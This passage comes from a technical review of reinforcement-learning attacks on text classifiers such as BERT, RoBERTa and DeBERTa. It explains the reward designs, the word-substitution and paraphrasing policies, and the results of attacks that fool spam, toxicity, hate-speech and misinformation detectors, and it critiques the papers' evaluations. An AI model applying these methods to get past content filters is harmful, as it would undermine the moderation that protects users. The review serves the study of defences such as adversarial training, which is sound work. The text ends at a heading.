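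Anyone rebuilding the attack would also need to correct the pseudocode, which tests the old score against ν to decide whether an edit succeeded. Step 2 selects only texts whose old score is above ν, so the test would never pass. It should use the new score. Sabir and colleagues report only one threshold value, the similarity limit of 0.60, so ν and the limits on spelling and grammar errors would have to come from their code.

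### Tests on emails, tweets, reviews and comments

The four datasets were Enron emails labelled as spam or not (244 words on average), tweets with the same labels (15 words), online comments labelled as toxic or not (70 words), and Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative (139 words). On each, Sabir and colleagues trained four convolutional and recurrent networks, which are older designs than BERT, and attacked the most accurate one. The attacked networks were between 89.6% and 98.3% accurate. They left out BERT because it did badly on their noisier datasets, which makes their results hard to compare with those of the many attacks that use BERT as the main victim.

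ReinforceBug trains its policies on 70% of the texts set aside for the attack and holds out the other 30%. On the held-out texts, the attack can edit only words on the list from training.

They compared ReinforceBug with TextFooler and TextBugger, a search-based attack that Li, Ji and colleagues introduced in *TextBugger* (2018). TextBugger first finds the sentences that most affect the victim's prediction, then ranks their words by how much deleting each one changes the victim's score, as TextFooler does. For each word it tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a character, swapping two neighbouring characters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is close on the keyboard, and replacing the word with a nearby one in an embedding space. It keeps the edit that lowers the victim's score most.

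In this table, the last four columns are for held-out texts:

| Data | Attack | Success, training texts | Success, held-out texts | Words changed | Similarity | Spelling errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | ReinforceBug | 33.2% | 31.8% | 10.4% | 0.88 | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| | TextFooler | 22.3% | 21.0% | 8.1% | 0.77 | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| | TextBugger | 43.1% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 0.62 | 13.4% | 17.3% |
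| Tweets | ReinforceBug | 15.0% | 12.7% | 13.4% | 0.76 | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| | TextFooler | 12.7% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 0.75 | 19.7% | 14.0% |
| | TextBugger | 66.0% | 64.7% | 20.5% | 0.59 | 26.4% | 58.2% |
| Yelp reviews | ReinforceBug | 39.4% | 46.2% | 5.8% | 0.89 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| | TextFooler | 33.8% | 39.3% | 4.0% | 0.81 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| | TextBugger | 44.9% | 50.4% | 26.7% | 0.67 | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Comments | ReinforceBug | 31.2% | 30.2% | 10.5% | 0.78 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
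| | TextFooler | 21.0% | 16.1% | 7.9% | 0.77 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| | TextBugger | 42.1% | 34.0% | 36.2% | 0.61 | 11.1% | 18.7% |

Sabir and colleagues write in their abstract that ReinforceBug is on average 10% more successful than TextFooler. If "10%" means percentage points, their results show a smaller gap of 7.3 points on the training texts and 8.0 on the held-out ones. In relative terms the gap is much larger than 10%, since ReinforceBug's 30.2% success rate on the held-out texts is about a third higher than TextFooler's 22.2%.

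The gap also varies widely around the average, from 14 points on held-out comments to 0.09 points on held-out tweets, which is about one tweet if the held-out set was 30% of the 3,900 available. ReinforceBug also changed more words in those tweets than TextFooler did and left more grammar errors, so it had no real advantage there. Sabir and colleagues attribute TextFooler's low success on tweets to its reliance on synonyms, which are hard to find for misspelt and informal words. That can't be the whole explanation, because ReinforceBug can also make typos and did no better. A 15-word tweet may contain too few words from the list, especially since hashtags, mentions and links are off limits.

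TextFooler learns nothing from the training texts, so its results show whether the held-out texts were easier or harder to attack. On Yelp, ReinforceBug's success rate rose from 39.4% on the training texts to 46.2% on the held-out texts, but TextFooler's rose by almost as much, so the held-out reviews were probably easier. On emails, both rates fell by just over one percentage point. Tweets were the only dataset where ReinforceBug's success fell relative to TextFooler's on new texts. These results are reasonable evidence that the word list and the policy remain useful on new texts from the same source. The trained policy also finished sooner than either search on all four held-out sets, and its texts usually fooled other victim models more often.

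### Problems with the comparison

TextBugger had a higher success rate than ReinforceBug on every dataset, by 18 points on average for held-out texts. Sabir and colleagues argue that its rate is an overestimate because its texts are so heavily altered. The results mostly support them. TextBugger changed about 31% of words on average, against 10% for ReinforceBug, with an average similarity of 0.62 against 0.83. (Sabir and colleagues write that TextBugger changed more than 59% of words, but the highest figure they report for any dataset is 47%.)

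However, Li and colleagues set TextBugger to give up on any text whose similarity falls below 0.8, so under that rule its successful texts could not average 0.62. Both papers measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so a difference in the measure is unlikely to explain the low average. Sabir and colleagues must have run TextBugger with a much lower limit or none. On tweets, its average similarity was below even ReinforceBug's limit of 0.60, so many of its successes would have failed ReinforceBug's checks. In Li and colleagues' own tests on film reviews, against ten commercial and public sentiment classifiers, TextBugger changed between 1% and 9% of words and succeeded on 66% to 100% of texts.

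TextFooler's success rates, by contrast, look oddly low. When Jin and colleagues attacked a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, TextFooler cut its accuracy from 96.0% to 2.1%, a success rate of about 98%. Sabir and colleagues report success rates of only 34% and 39% against a similar network with nearly the same accuracy. They also report fewer changed words, about 4% against 10.6%, so their version may have stopped earlier or faced tighter limits. Or they may have counted success differently. In describing their method, they define the success rate as the share of generated adversarial texts that meet all the constraints, rather than the share of original texts that the attack gets the classifier to mislabel. They don't explain how they applied this definition to the other two attacks.

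The methods also differed in which tokens they protected. ReinforceBug left every web address intact, but TextFooler changed 99% of those in the training tweets and TextBugger changed 98%. With the same protection, both would have had fewer words to attack and would probably have succeeded less often. But ReinforceBug had an advantage over TextFooler, which could use only synonyms, because it had 13 other operations. The results don't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the learned policy.

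Such differences can outweigh a gap of 7 or 8 points. Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time from their stricter version of TextFooler, which succeeded on 5.3% of Yelp reviews. Removing the limit on how far a substitute could be from the original word raised success to 74.6%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. A fair test would compare ReinforceBug with a greedy search that uses the same 14 operations, protected tokens and limits.

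The text-quality figures also need care, and it is safer to compare attacks within one test than across the two. TextFooler treats the training and held-out texts the same way, so its error rates should be similar on both. Yet its spelling errors on tweets rise from 5.2% to 19.7%, and its grammar errors on emails fall from 21.8% to 11.0%. Sabir and colleagues may have counted errors differently in the two tests. Three of TextBugger's figures for emails are identical to two decimal places in both tests, which looks like a copying mistake.

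ReinforceBug's similarity scores are higher than TextFooler's on all four datasets, but they don't show that its texts keep their meaning. Its scores are highest on emails and Yelp reviews, the two datasets with the longest texts, where each changed word is a smaller share of the text. The minimum score of 0.60 is also lenient, since Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler required 0.98. Sabir and colleagues did not ask human readers to judge any of their texts.

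### Which edits the policy preferred

On all four datasets, ReinforceBug most often added a related word or substituted a synonym. It used the common kinds of typo moderately often, and lookalike characters rarely. In one of Sabir and colleagues' examples, the victim labels a harmless tweet as spam after the attack. The edited tweet ends with "my family relatives", where "relatives" looks like an added word. In another example, adding an "x" to the end of an insult is enough to make the victim label a toxic comment as harmless with 83% confidence.

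The reward probably explains part of this pattern. A synonym or an added word rarely counts as a spelling error, so it keeps the denominator small, and an added word leaves the original in place, which helps the similarity score. Lookalikes are also rare, according to Sabir and colleagues, because the operation offers fewer replacements per word. This would be true even of a policy that had learned nothing. If "solid" has ten synonyms and four lookalike spellings, a policy picking at random among all the possible actions will choose a synonym two and a half times as often as a lookalike. After only 30 episodes, some of the measured preference could be left over from this starting point.

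Sabir and colleagues do not report a comparison with an untrained policy that uses the same word list, operations and checks, so it is unclear how much of the success rate is due to PPO. The attack keeps only the edits that lower the victim's score, so even random actions would gradually push many texts towards the wrong label.

The words that affected the most texts were "click", "attached", "thanks" and "deal" in emails, and "news", "trump" and "police" in tweets. Sabir and colleagues conclude that the victim models are vulnerable to these words whatever the text. This gives anyone repairing a spam filter a short list of words on which the filter relies too heavily. The conclusion is less secure for the other two datasets. The influential words in reviews include "great" and "best", and changing "stupid" and "idiot" in comments made the victim model rate the comments as less toxic. These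 words carry much of the meaning the classifier is supposed to detect, so replacing an insult with a milder word may also change the comment's true label.

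## TPRL, a paraphrasing model trained with PPO

TPRL, the attack that Kassem and Saad built on a paraphrasing model, rewrites the whole sentence, whereas ReinforceBug changes single words. For example, one film review calls William Shatner's pompous professor "the sole bright spot", which TPRL rewrites as the "only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor".

TPRL stands for targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning. "Targeted" means that the paraphraser is trained to exploit one classifier's weaknesses. The attack itself is untargeted, because the reward depends only on the probability of the true label and any wrong label will do. Confusingly, Kassem and Saad call the same model without reinforcement learning "untargeted paraphrasing". This plain paraphraser is the most useful baseline in their experiments.

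TPRL was built mainly to improve classifiers rather than to break them. After the attack, the texts TPRL generated are added to the classifier's training data, and the classifier is retrained. This is called adversarial training.

### Learning to paraphrase

TPRL starts from FLAN-T5-large, a language model that takes one text as input and produces another. Kassem and Saad merged seven collections of paraphrases, with 560,550 sentence pairs in total, and removed the pairs that might teach the model to copy. These were pairs whose sentences shared more than half of their words or more than 70% of their three-word sequences, or whose shared words were mostly in the same order. They also removed pairs with a semantic similarity below 50%. This left 96,073 pairs.

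They trained the model on 76,857 of these pairs for nine epochs (passes through the data) and kept the rest for validation and testing. This produced the plain paraphraser, which was trained without using any victim classifier. PPO then trains a copy of it against one classifier on one dataset for 30 epochs.

### The reward

For an original text x with true label y and a paraphrase x′, the reward is:

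r = 0.5 × (1 − p(y|x′)) + 0.5 × MI(x, x′)

Here p(y|x′) is the victim's probability for the true label, so the attack needs score access. MI is mutual implication, a measure from 0 to 1 of whether the two texts mean the same. Three invented paraphrases show how the halves work together:

| Paraphrase | p(y\|x′) | MI | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning, doesn't affect the victim | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
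| Keeps the meaning, fools the victim | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reverses the meaning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A paraphrase that satisfies only one half of the formula receives a reward of about 0.50. The policy can also trade one half for the other, since a 0.2 drop in mutual implication exactly offsets a 0.2 drop in the victim's probability for the correct label. The reward has no bonus for flipping the label, so a fall in that probability from 0.95 to 0.55 adds as much as a fall from 0.55 to 0.15, although with two labels only the second makes the victim wrong.

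The KL penalty, with its weight β of 0.2, limits how much training can achieve. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty gives each paraphrase a probability proportional to:

π_ref(x′|x) × exp(r / β)

where π_ref is the plain paraphraser. Fooling the victim adds at most 0.5 to the reward, so it can multiply a paraphrase's odds by at most exp(0.5/0.2) ≈ 12, compared with an equally faithful paraphrase that has no effect. Suppose one in ten of the plain paraphraser's outputs fools the victim completely and the other nine do nothing. The odds are 1 to 9 before training and at best about 12 to 9 after it, a success rate of 58%. With β = 0.1 the limit would be 94%.

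### Mutual implication

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, treat two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They argue that the usual similarity scores depend too much on shared words and sentence structure. BLEURT, a learned score that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1, gave only −0.06 to "So, can we please get out of here?" and "So is it okay if we please go?", but 0.41 to "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!".

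Kassem and Saad chose mutual implication for the same reason. Buying an iPad doesn't entail buying a laptop, or the reverse, so the measure should reject the swap that BERTScore accepts. They compute it with a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, run once in each direction:

MI(A, B) = ½ × [P(A entails B) + P(B entails A)]

Averaging the two entailment probabilities makes the test weaker than Nighojkar and Licato's, which requires entailment both ways. For example, "The acting is superb" entails "The acting is good", but the second doesn't entail the first. If the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.10, the average is 0.54, which passes the minimum of 0.50 that Kassem and Saad later use to filter texts for adversarial training. On a dataset that grades reviews from very negative to very positive, that paraphrase could change the true label.

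However, a strict test would reject about a third of the pairs that people accept as paraphrases. In the annotated corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the pairs that people marked as paraphrases entailed each other in both directions. Another 28% did so in one direction and 8% in neither. This is a fair argument for a softer score, but not for a threshold as low as 0.50.

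Entailment classifiers also make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. The one that Nighojkar and Licato used accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!" and rejected a correct paraphrase with the added detail that Fort Lauderdale is in Florida. One of TPRL's examples is doubtful too. The original review praises *The Bourne Identity* for proving that "a fresh take is always possible", and the paraphrase praises it for proving that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel". Both reviews are positive, but they praise the film for nearly opposite reasons.

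### Sampling and scoring the paraphrases

Kassem and Saad describe their training algorithm as natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), a variant of PPO. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues designed it in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) because they suspected that the huge number of possible tokens was a main cause of unstable training. Top-p sampling, the looser kind of mask described earlier, normally takes its permitted tokens from the current policy. NLPO takes them from a second copy, the masking policy, which it replaces with the current policy only after a fixed number of updates. A token outside the permitted set therefore stays unavailable until the next replacement, even if recent updates have made it likely. This should slow any drift towards odd wording. On tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, Ramamurthy and colleagues found NLPO more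 stable than PPO and better at balancing reward against fluency.

It is unclear how much of this TPRL uses. Kassem and Saad don't state how often they replace the masking policy, and they trained with a different library from the one in which Ramamurthy and colleagues released NLPO. They may have used ordinary PPO with top-p sampling, which they don't compare with NLPO.

For each text, the paraphraser writes ten candidates of about the original's length. Parrot, an existing paraphrasing tool, rates each for adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency, and only the best candidate is sent to the victim and receives a reward. This takes one query instead of ten. But garbled candidates that are filtered out don't receive a low reward, so training does little to make them less likely, and the same selection step is probably still needed when using the trained policy.

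### How well the attack works

Kassem and Saad attacked five classifiers: the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and DeBERTa-v3-large. The texts came from five datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 contain sentences from film reviews, with two and five sentiment labels respectively. AG News contains news labeled by topic. The other two datasets contain posts, labeled as hateful or not in one and as offensive or not in the other.

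Kassem and Saad compared TPRL with two baselines besides the plain paraphraser. SCPN, from 2018, rewrites a sentence to fit ten grammatical templates. Its code includes no rule for choosing among the results, so Kassem and Saad queried the victim with all ten and kept the one with the best combination of confusion and mutual implication. StyleAdv, from 2021, rewrites the text in the style of the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, song lyrics or tweets. It makes ten versions in each style, queries the victim with all 50, and chooses the one most similar to the original among those that fool the victim.

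The table gives each victim's accuracy on the attack texts before adversarial training, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Victim | SCPN | StyleAdv | Plain paraphraser | TPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.4% | 30.6% | 64.4% | 34.8% |
| BERT-large | 70.9% | 30.0% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.5% | 29.3% | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.5% | 28.0% | 89.8% | 40.3% |
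| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.8% | 36.8% | 63.4% | 34.7% |

These are after-attack accuracies, so they also count texts that the victim misclassified before the attack. On SST-5, the victims misclassified more than 40% of the original texts.

StyleAdv was the strongest attack on every victim except DeBERTa, but it had 50 attempts at each text. If each attempt had a 3% chance of fooling the victim, independently of the others, at least one of the 50 would succeed 78% of the time. StyleAdv also distorted the texts more. Its average mutual implication was 57% to 59%, against about 90% for TPRL, and a grammar classifier accepted about 57% of its texts, against 86% to 87% of TPRL's. The grammar result is better evidence because PPO trained TPRL to score well on mutual implication. In a small human evaluation, 72% of TPRL's texts kept the original sentiment, so not all of its texts are valid either.

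The comparison with the plain paraphraser is the best test of PPO. Averaged over the five victims, accuracy was 70.0% on the plain paraphraser's texts and 37.7% on TPRL's. But the two averages probably cover different datasets, because Kassem and Saad report that the plain paraphraser's texts for SST-2, hate speech and offensive speech failed the mutual-implication filter. The plain paraphraser's texts must also have differed between victims, because their average mutual implication was 73% for DeBERTa and 92% for BERT-base, although the paraphraser uses no information about the victim.

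This problem doesn't seem to explain the gap. If the plain paraphraser's average for BERT-base covers only SST-5 and AG News, its paraphrases lowered BERT-base's accuracy by about 9 points, from 73.7% on the original texts in those two datasets. TPRL's texts for BERT-base came from four datasets and lowered its accuracy by 46 points, from 80.8% on the originals. PPO training evidently made the paraphraser much better at fooling classifiers.

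It is less clear that PPO was needed to get this result. The plain paraphraser received no feedback from the victim, while SCPN and StyleAdv could choose among 10 and 50 attempts, respectively. A fairer baseline would sample 50 versions from the plain paraphraser, query the victim with each, and keep the best. Kassem and Saad didn't try this, so we don't know whether training finds attacks that repeated sampling misses or only reduces the number of queries needed at attack time.

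### The effect of adversarial training

For adversarial training, Kassem and Saad paraphrased every training text, removed paraphrases with a mutual implication below 0.50, added the rest to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. On average, they added only 135 texts for hate speech and 359 for SST-2, compared with 3,825 for AG News.

Accuracy on TPRL's attack texts rose by 7.7 points on average, to between 42% and 49%, so the retrained classifiers still got more than half of them wrong. The same procedure with StyleAdv raised accuracy on StyleAdv's own texts by 21 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary texts in 21 of 22 cases. TPRL usually raised ordinary accuracy a little:

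| Victim | SST-2 | SST-5 | AG News | Hate speech | Offensive speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.88 → 91.15 | 53.52 → 52.39 | 93.97 → 94.46 | – | 84.76 → 85.11 |
| BERT-large | 91.43 → 92.58 | 53.52 → 54.93 | 94.18 → 94.36 | – | 85.11 → 85.58 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.34 → 94.00 | 54.79 → 56.15 | 93.78 → 93.93 | 91.90 → 92.45 | 83.95 → 85.00 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.73 → 94.72 | 58.30 → 58.95 | 93.92 → 94.21 | 92.45 → 92.05 | 85.93 → 84.53 |
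| DeBERTa-v3-large | 94.89 → 95.82 | 58.46 → 58.77 | 93.92 → 94.22 | 89.50 → 92.30 | 84.65 → 85.93 |

Accuracy rose in 19 of the 23 cases and fell in four, including RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Another of the four is BERT-base on SST-5, but an appendix gives its accuracy after training as 53.52%, which would mean no change. The average change was +0.51 points, and 15 of the 23 changes were smaller than one point.

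Individually, changes this small mean very little. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so RoBERTa-base's fall of 0.34 points amounts to about six sentences. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that a test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 1.02 points over the best SST-2 classifier of the time. Of the five SST-2 changes, only BERT-large's gain of 1.15 points is larger than that.

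That estimate allows for the limited number of test sentences but not for chance in training. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 five times, changing only the random seed. On average, two of the resulting classifiers disagreed on about 1.9% of the sentences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a different kind of fine-tuning, the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote. Kassem and Saad used the same seed before and after adding their texts, but this doesn't remove the variation, because the extra texts change the order in which the classifier sees its training data.

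The 23 changes together are better evidence of a gain than any single change. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, 19 or more rises would happen about once in 770 times. The cases are not independent, since classifiers share test sets, but a real average gain of around half a point is plausible.

The largest gain, DeBERTa's 2.80 points on hate speech, may only reflect a recovery from failed training. DeBERTa scored exactly 89.50% both before adversarial training and after training with SCPN's texts. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if both classifiers had learned to label every post as harmless. Excluding this result, the average gain is 0.41 points.

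Failed training seems to have affected the baselines' results. After adversarial training with either SCPN's or StyleAdv's texts, RoBERTa-large scored 49.91% on SST-2, which has two labels, and 23.07% on SST-5, which has five. On offensive speech, RoBERTa-large and BERT-large both scored 72.09% with either set of texts. Classifiers that had learned different things would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so each probably gave every text the same label.

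Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a training run failed if its accuracy is no better than always choosing the most common label. They found such failures in large models and traced them to a training signal that nearly vanishes in the lower layers, which a better training procedure largely prevents. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one of ten RoBERTa runs that differed only in their seeds never correctly identified a positive example. TPRL's texts also produced the 72.09% score when Kassem and Saad trained RoBERTa-large on texts made against BERT-base to test their claim that one policy serves several classifiers. These scores therefore aren't evidence that SCPN's and StyleAdv's texts are harmful, and they exaggerate TPRL's lead.

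TPRL's advantage over the plain paraphraser in ordinary accuracy is very small. In the nine direct comparisons available on SST-5 and AG News, TPRL was ahead in seven, by at most 0.68 points, and its average lead over all nine was 0.26 points. Even the larger gains on SST-5 didn't depend on PPO. RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 54.79% to 56.15% with TPRL's texts and to 56.19% with the plain paraphraser's, while BERT-large's rose by 1.41 points with TPRL and 1.32 with the plain paraphraser. Training on varied paraphrases seems to account for most of this improvement, whether or not the paraphrases fool the classifier.

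This comparison isn't possible on the other three datasets, because the plain paraphraser's texts didn't pass the filter. TPRL's texts did, perhaps because of the mutual-implication half of its reward. PPO may have helped on these datasets by teaching the paraphraser to keep the meaning of short, informal texts, apart from teaching it to fool the victim. Kassem and Saad could have separated the two effects by training another policy with only the mutual-implication reward.

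## Learning to Attack and SDM-Attack, two word-substitution policies trained without PPO

Learning to Attack and SDM-Attack replace words with others of similar meaning, as TextFooler does, but each trains a policy to help choose the replacements. Both use REINFORCE, which has no value network or clipping. They differ mainly in whether they reuse the policy. With score access, Learning to Attack trains a per-sentence policy and discards it after that sentence. SDM-Attack trains one shared policy on a set of texts, which it can then apply to any text.

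TPRL's paraphraser is also a shared policy, and the idea is older than all three systems. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) presents a network that takes an unseen text and generates an altered version. Its reward combines fooling the classifier, making few changes and keeping the meaning.

### A new policy for every sentence

Search-based attacks need many queries because they follow fixed rules and can't learn, according to Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*. Their own policy, in the score-access version, is not a neural network. For a sentence of m words it consists of two sets of probabilities:

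- **p** has one entry per word, the probability of choosing that word for replacement. Each entry starts at 1/m.
- **q** has one entry for every possible substitute of every word. If a word has n substitutes, each starts at 1/n.

A 20-word sentence with 50 substitutes per word therefore has 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 entries. The attack adjusts them in rounds:

1. Draw a quarter of the words at random according to p, without drawing any word twice.
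2. Draw a substitute for each of these words according to q.
3. Make the substitutions one after another and query the victim after each. If the label flips, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute a reward for each substitution, update p and q with REINFORCE, and start again from the original sentence.

The reward for the t-th substitution is:

rₜ = P(y|x) − P(y|xₜ)

Here y is the true label, x is the original sentence and xₜ is the sentence after t substitutions. The formula measures the whole drop since the start of the round, so a substitution also earns credit for the ones before it. Suppose the first of three substitutions lowers the probability of the true label from 0.99 to 0.60 and the other two do nothing. With the discount of 0.4 that Zang and colleagues use, the returns are:

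| Substitution | Probability afterwards | Drop it caused | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The second substitution achieved nothing, but its return is 90% of the first one's. REINFORCE makes all three substitutions more likely in the next round. Over many rounds, the useful substitution should still become more likely than the useless ones, because their returns are lower whenever they come before it. Measuring each drop from the previous version of the sentence, as in the training loop described earlier, would distinguish them immediately.

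The attack has few rounds to learn from. On film reviews it averaged between 81 and 93 queries per sentence, depending on the source of substitutes, and a 20-word sentence uses up to five queries per round, which gives about 16 to 19 rounds. In 16 rounds the attack draws 80 substitutions, so each word comes up about four times, but the draws cover at most 80 of the 1,000 possible substitutes. The attack can therefore learn something about which words matter, but it has little chance to learn which substitute is best unless each word has only a handful of substitutes.

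Zang and colleagues attacked four victims whose output scores the attack could see: ALBERT on film-review sentences, XLNet on news topics, RoBERTa on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a commercial sentiment service from Microsoft. They measured success rates at different query limits, up to 1,000 queries per sentence, or 300 for the commercial service. The learned attack had a higher success rate than every rival on every victim, though all the attacks did badly when the limit was very low. Human judges found its texts about as valid as its rivals'.

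Zang and colleagues compared the learned attack with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, a greedy search, and the particle-swarm search that Zang had earlier adapted to text with other colleagues. Each of these searches takes its substitutes from a different source, so Zang and colleagues ran the learned attack once with each source and compared it with the search that uses the same one. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because the results reflect the search method rather than looser synonyms.

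The comparisons with the three rivals don't measure how much the learning contributes, because none of the rivals is the same random sampler with p and q left at their starting values. Since the attack tries several substitutions at once and restarts often, some of its success could come from the sampling alone.

Zang and colleagues describe their attack as learning from its history and storing what it learns in its parameters. With score access, that history covers only earlier attempts on the same sentence. Each new sentence has its own words and substitutes, so the probabilities start out equal again. In this respect the attack resembles Guo and colleagues' search.

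### Starting from a substitute victim

With label-only access, the attack can't measure a drop in probability, so Zang and colleagues give a reward of −1 to every substitution that fails to flip the label. After five failures in a row, the returns run from −1.65 for the first substitution to −1 for the last. REINFORCE then makes all five less likely, whether they nearly flipped the label or had no effect. A success ends the attack and the policy learns nothing from it, so within a sentence the policy can only learn to avoid substitutions it has already tried.

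It therefore needs a better starting point than equal probabilities, and Zang and colleagues get one by training a shared policy against a substitute victim whose scores they can see. They replace both sets of probabilities with versions that apply to any sentence:

- A small network on top of BERT computes p from the sentence. BERT itself stays fixed, so training adjusts only about 25,000 parameters.
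- A table stores one set of substitute probabilities for each word in the vocabulary.

The network can rate "great" as important in one sentence and unimportant in another, but the table's substitution probabilities don't depend on context. If "great" has a 0.3 probability of becoming "outstanding" in one sentence, it has the same probability in every other sentence.

The substitute victim was a BERT classifier, and the real victims were ALBERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and another commercial sentiment service. After training, the attack takes its starting probabilities from the shared policy and then continues in rounds on each sentence, with the reward of −1.

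This version also had higher success rates than all three baselines, but the baselines were weaker. Two were the genetic and particle-swarm searches, given only a success-or-failure signal instead of the victim's scores. The third encodes the whole sentence as numbers, adds noise and decodes the result. None of them could train on a substitute victim, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the policy from the benefit of that training.

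Zang and colleagues also tried the shared starting point with score access and found only a marginal improvement, which they judged not worth the extra time. Stored knowledge may matter less when the victim's scores already show which edits help. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a shared policy must be better.

A shared policy can also learn without any reward. Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, first built a search-based attack that paraphrases phrases or replaces single words. At each step it queries the victim with every candidate, and if none succeeds, it continues from the most damaging one. They then trained a BERT-based model to predict which candidate the search would pick, using a local copy of the victim. During training, the model follows its own choices, and each text it reaches is labelled with the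 search's choice, so the model also learns what to do after a mistake. Imitation avoids the noisy gradients of REINFORCE because every training example has a label. But the search is greedy, so the model also learns to choose each edit for its immediate effect.

### SDM-Attack chooses the word and leaves the replacement to a search

TextFooler ranks words only once, on the original text, so it can underrate words that support the same label. In "a moving and beautifully acted film", deleting either "moving" or "beautifully" may barely change the classifier's output, since the other word is enough to make the review positive. Both words then rank low. After TextFooler replaces "moving" with a weaker word, the label may depend on "beautifully", but "beautifully" keeps its low rank.

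Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, designed SDM-Attack to take account of how each substitution affects the next. Each step involves two decisions:

1. A BERT-based network, the word finder, chooses which word of the current text to change.
2. A search over 50 synonyms chooses the replacement.

The attack repeats these steps on the altered text. REINFORCE trains only the word finder, which uses the same parameters for every sentence, so training on one review can help with the next. Fang and colleagues trained it on 2,500 texts, which took between 2 and 16 hours.

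The reward gives a weight of 1 each to changing the label and keeping the text fluent, and a weight of 0.2 to similarity to the original. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a text that loses 0.3 in similarity loses only 0.06 of reward, which is small compared with the reward for changing the label. The finder therefore has little reason to preserve the meaning, so preserving it depends mostly on the list of synonyms.

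Fang and colleagues compared SDM-Attack with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and A2T in attacks on a BERT classifier. BERT-Attack uses a BERT language model to propose replacements that fit the context, and A2T is a faster attack meant for adversarial training. SDM-Attack had the highest success rate, 91.4% on IMDB film reviews and 95.8% on Yelp reviews. It changed a share of words comparable to that of the other attacks, and its texts were about as similar to the originals as theirs.

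Rates this high are common on long reviews because they contain many words an attacker can change. TextFooler reached an even higher rate on Yelp reviews in Jin and colleagues' test, though against an older type of classifier. So SDM-Attack's lead is informative within Fang and colleagues' test, but its 95.8% rate is not exceptional.

Adversarial training reduced SDM-Attack's success rate on Yelp from 95.8% to 82.5%, so about four times as many reviews withstood the attack. A word finder trained against the original classifier may understate what an attacker could achieve against the retrained one, so a test of the defence should also include a new finder trained against the retrained classifier.

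### How much of the success is learned

SDM-Attack's success rate depends on both its policy, which finds the words to replace, and its search, which chooses among 50 synonyms for each word. Even with a finder that picked words at random, the search would make some attacks succeed. How much a good finder helps probably depends on the text, as it did for the deletion ranking in Yoo and colleagues' tests.

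XARELLO, a later shared policy, gives a more direct measure of what training adds. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) trained it to attack classifiers that detect misinformation. The policy learns through Q-learning to estimate the total reward that will follow each possible edit, and at attack time it picks the edit with the highest estimate. It chooses both the token to change and the replacement, from 20 candidates per token. Its reward is 1 for fooling the victim, and otherwise the change in the victim's score.

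Przybyła and colleagues ran the same attack with and without training. The table shows the share of texts for which each attack fooled a BERT classifier:

| Task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in single sentences | 69.7% | 76.9% | 96.2% |
| Fact-checking | 77.0% | 86.2% | 99.5% |
| Rumours in discussion threads | 43.9% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| Biased news articles | 96.5% | 56.0% | 58.3% |

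On the two tasks with short texts, training raised the success rate by 19 and 13 points, but the untrained version already beat BERT-Attack on both. The untrained version can restart from the original text up to 17 times and make 200 edits in all, and a penalty on repeated edits keeps its attempts different. Most of the trained attack's success on these tasks would therefore be possible without learning anything about the victim, though the trained attack needed far fewer queries to find texts that worked.

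Training added only 2 points on news articles. An article can fill the model's 512-token window, which gives about 10,000 possible edits, but each training attempt stopped after five. Five edits rarely change the label of a long article, so the policy seldom received the reward for success.

XARELLO's rates also include texts that few readers would accept. Its reward has no term for meaning or fluency, and on propaganda its texts were on average less similar to the originals than BERT-Attack's. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful texts and found that the policy relied heavily on replacing pieces of words, such as changing "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically".

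### What PPO might change

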